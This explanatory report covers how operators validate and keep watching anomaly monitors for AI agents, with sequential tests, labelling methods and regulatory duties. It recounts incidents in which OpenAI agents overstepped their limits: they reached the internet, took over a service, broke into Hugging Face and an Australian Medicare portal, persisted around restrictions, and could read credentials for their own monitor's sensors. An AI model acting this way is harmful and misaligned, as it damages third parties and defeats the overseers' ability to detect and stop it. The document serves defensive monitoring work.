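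OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July a service outage triggered another alert, and responders found that agents had taken control of the service. They repaired it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage response didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

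27 June would count as a success in a test that only checked whether the tool raised an alert. The failure came afterwards, when people judged how serious the alert was. OpenAI has since changed the default so that severe alerts page staff day and night, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This should reduce delays, but it also makes every false alarm more disruptive, and OpenAI hasn't published how many there have been.

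OpenAI also states that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour. The claim is plausible, but it describes performance on a case that OpenAI had already used to improve the monitor.

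Monitors can be exposed to the agents they watch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. Operators should keep such credentials out of agents' reach, because an agent that controls the sensors could prevent alerts.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion through a review of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, not through a live alarm, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the rest of the timeline, based on government documents. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed a public inbox for security tips 29 days after that. Staff at Services Australia, the agency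 that runs the portal, read the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the intrusion.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the systems that missed this intrusion might also have missed a worse one.

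The review resembles an audit of unflagged runs and covered billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on it and had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a billion normal runs would produce 100,000 false alarms, which helps explain why such a review takes time. The review's recall is unknown, so the number of incidents it finds is a minimum.

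Some detections are much faster. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. But an average over known incidents would make detection look quicker than it is, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found.

### Why a validated figure expires

A measured recall or false positive rate describes one detector monitoring one agent used by one group of people. In *CENTRY*, a paper proposing a statistical model of AI risk, Banerjee and Raju (2026) point out that updates, new data, different hardware and changing users all alter a system's risk after deployment.

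A new model version can introduce behaviour that the monitor's test did not include. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while the long-running model kept looking for a way to continue. A monitor could therefore have performed well on the earlier models' runs while being tested on few examples of such persistence. Behaviour can also change during a single training run. In one run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, became much more common.

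New tools change the mix of sessions, which can raise a detector's false positive rate even if the detector stays the same. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of normal sessions that only read data and 3% of those that take action. If the share of normal sessions that take action also rose from 27% to 65%, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.1%.

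New users have a similar effect. Fishbein found that AI-related alerts grew by 685% between February and June 2026, so a team that planned its reviewing time in February would have had almost eight times as many alerts by June. At several companies, the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop set off an unchanged rule for detecting ransomware because normal use of work computers had shifted.

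Reviewers' response to alerts can also worsen over time, as Axelsson warned. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout figure of 71% among staff who handle security alerts.

Finally, vendors update their monitors. Salivio (2026), in *Codenotary launches AgentMon 3 for AI agent security*, reports that the version of Codenotary's monitor released in July has policies that adapt as a customer's agents operate. Codenotary's 7% figure dates from June, so it may not apply to this version.

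### Watching the figures between tests

If an operator checks for such changes with a new significance test each week, a false warning becomes likely over a year. When nothing has changed and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one in 52 weeks is 93%. Anytime-valid methods limit the chance of a false warning over the whole period, however often the operator checks.

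One such method uses the same kind of fair bet that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies to the steps of a run. Suppose the operator has evidence that the detector's false positive rate is at most 1% and wants to know if it rises to about 3%. The operator starts with an imaginary $1 and goes through a random sample of normal runs in order:

- If the detector flagged the run, multiply the money by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
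- If it didn't, multiply the money by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

At a true rate of 1% the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. At lower rates the operator loses money on average, so a threshold of $20 again limits the chance of a false warning to 5%. One flag in the first 100 runs would leave the operator with $0.40. Seven flags in 230 runs would leave about $23, enough to trigger a warning.

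Repeating the bet against other rates gives an anytime-valid lower bound, the highest rate ruled out so far. The operator can raise a warning when this bound exceeds the tolerated rate.

A long period with few flags makes the bet slower to detect a later rise. After 1,000 runs with ten flags, the money would be down to about $0.0001. If the flag rate then rose to 3%, a warning would take about 930 more runs, compared with about 230 from a fresh start. The operator should therefore restart the bet after every known change, though each restart adds another chance, of up to 5%, of a false warning.

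The bet also needs correct labels, since a flagged run counts against the detector only if the run was normal. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Banerjee and Raju describe in their survey of earlier work, reduces the labelling that people have to do. It combines a model's labels on many cases with a small set of true labels, and from these it calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the risk. The underlying estimate is

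estimate = average model label on all cases + average of (true label − model label) on the checked cases

Suppose a detector raises 4,000 alerts in a month, and a language model judges 60% of them to be false. People check 200 randomly chosen alerts and find that the model labeled 14 false alerts as true and 6 true alerts as false. The correction adds (14 − 6)/200, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated share of false alerts is 64%. The standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the 200 human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take roughly 200 more checks. The sequential method updates its bound as new labels arrive, without waiting for the end of the month.

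This works less well for missed anomalies. If 0.1% of unflagged runs are anomalous and the model mislabels 1% of them, its mistakes outnumber the anomalies, and correcting for those mistakes adds more uncertainty than its labels remove. An operator could give the model's labels less weight, but would then gain little from them.

Banerjee and Raju mainly criticize existing monitors because they detect when risk has crossed a threshold but not what caused it. CENTRY is meant to attribute changes in risk to data, hardware or models, and the paper supports this with an illustrative example and theorems that hold under stated assumptions. An operator can often get a first idea of the cause more simply, by comparing the date of the warning with a log of recent changes.

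### Changes that call for a new test

An operator who already has good reason to expect different results shouldn't wait for a statistical warning. The table gives suggested starting points.

| Change | Figures that may no longer hold | First test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model or system instructions | Recall and false positive rate | Replay on the new version's runs, then planted faults |
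| New tool or permission | Recall on the hazards it creates | Planted faults that use the tool, with a check that the logs record them |
| New group of users | False positive rate and prevalence | Shadow mode on that group's sessions |
| New threshold, judge model or logging software | All of them | The full set of tests on fresh data |
| More alerts per reviewer, or new reviewers | Share of harm prevented | Unannounced drills |
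| An incident that raised no alert | Recall | A search of past runs for similar cases, then new variants of the fault |

Small adjustments to a monitor also call for new tests. OpenAI writes that the first version of its long-run safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has continued to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Supporting that claim requires a new recall test as well as a count of interruptions.

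### Duties under the EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy. The Act doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe test data. A provider could therefore declare an F1 score from a balanced synthetic test, though it should arguably mention that anomalies are much rarer in live use, since that is a foreseeable circumstance.

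Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must follow a written plan and collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interactions with other AI systems. The article doesn't require an anomaly detector, but dated results from audits, drills and sequential tests would be useful evidence.

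The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Many software agents will fall into neither group. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and both of the OpenAI incidents began in internal tests.

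The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organisations monitor a system's behaviour in production and document how far their test results apply beyond the test conditions. It also recommends that their plans for after deployment cover user feedback, incident response, recovery and change management. As Banerjee and Raju note, such frameworks organise the work but don't calculate risk from a system's observed behaviour, so operators have to choose their own sample sizes and limits.

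Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI recording the Medicare intrusion and sending its email, but not the 54 days before that, when nobody had found the intrusion.
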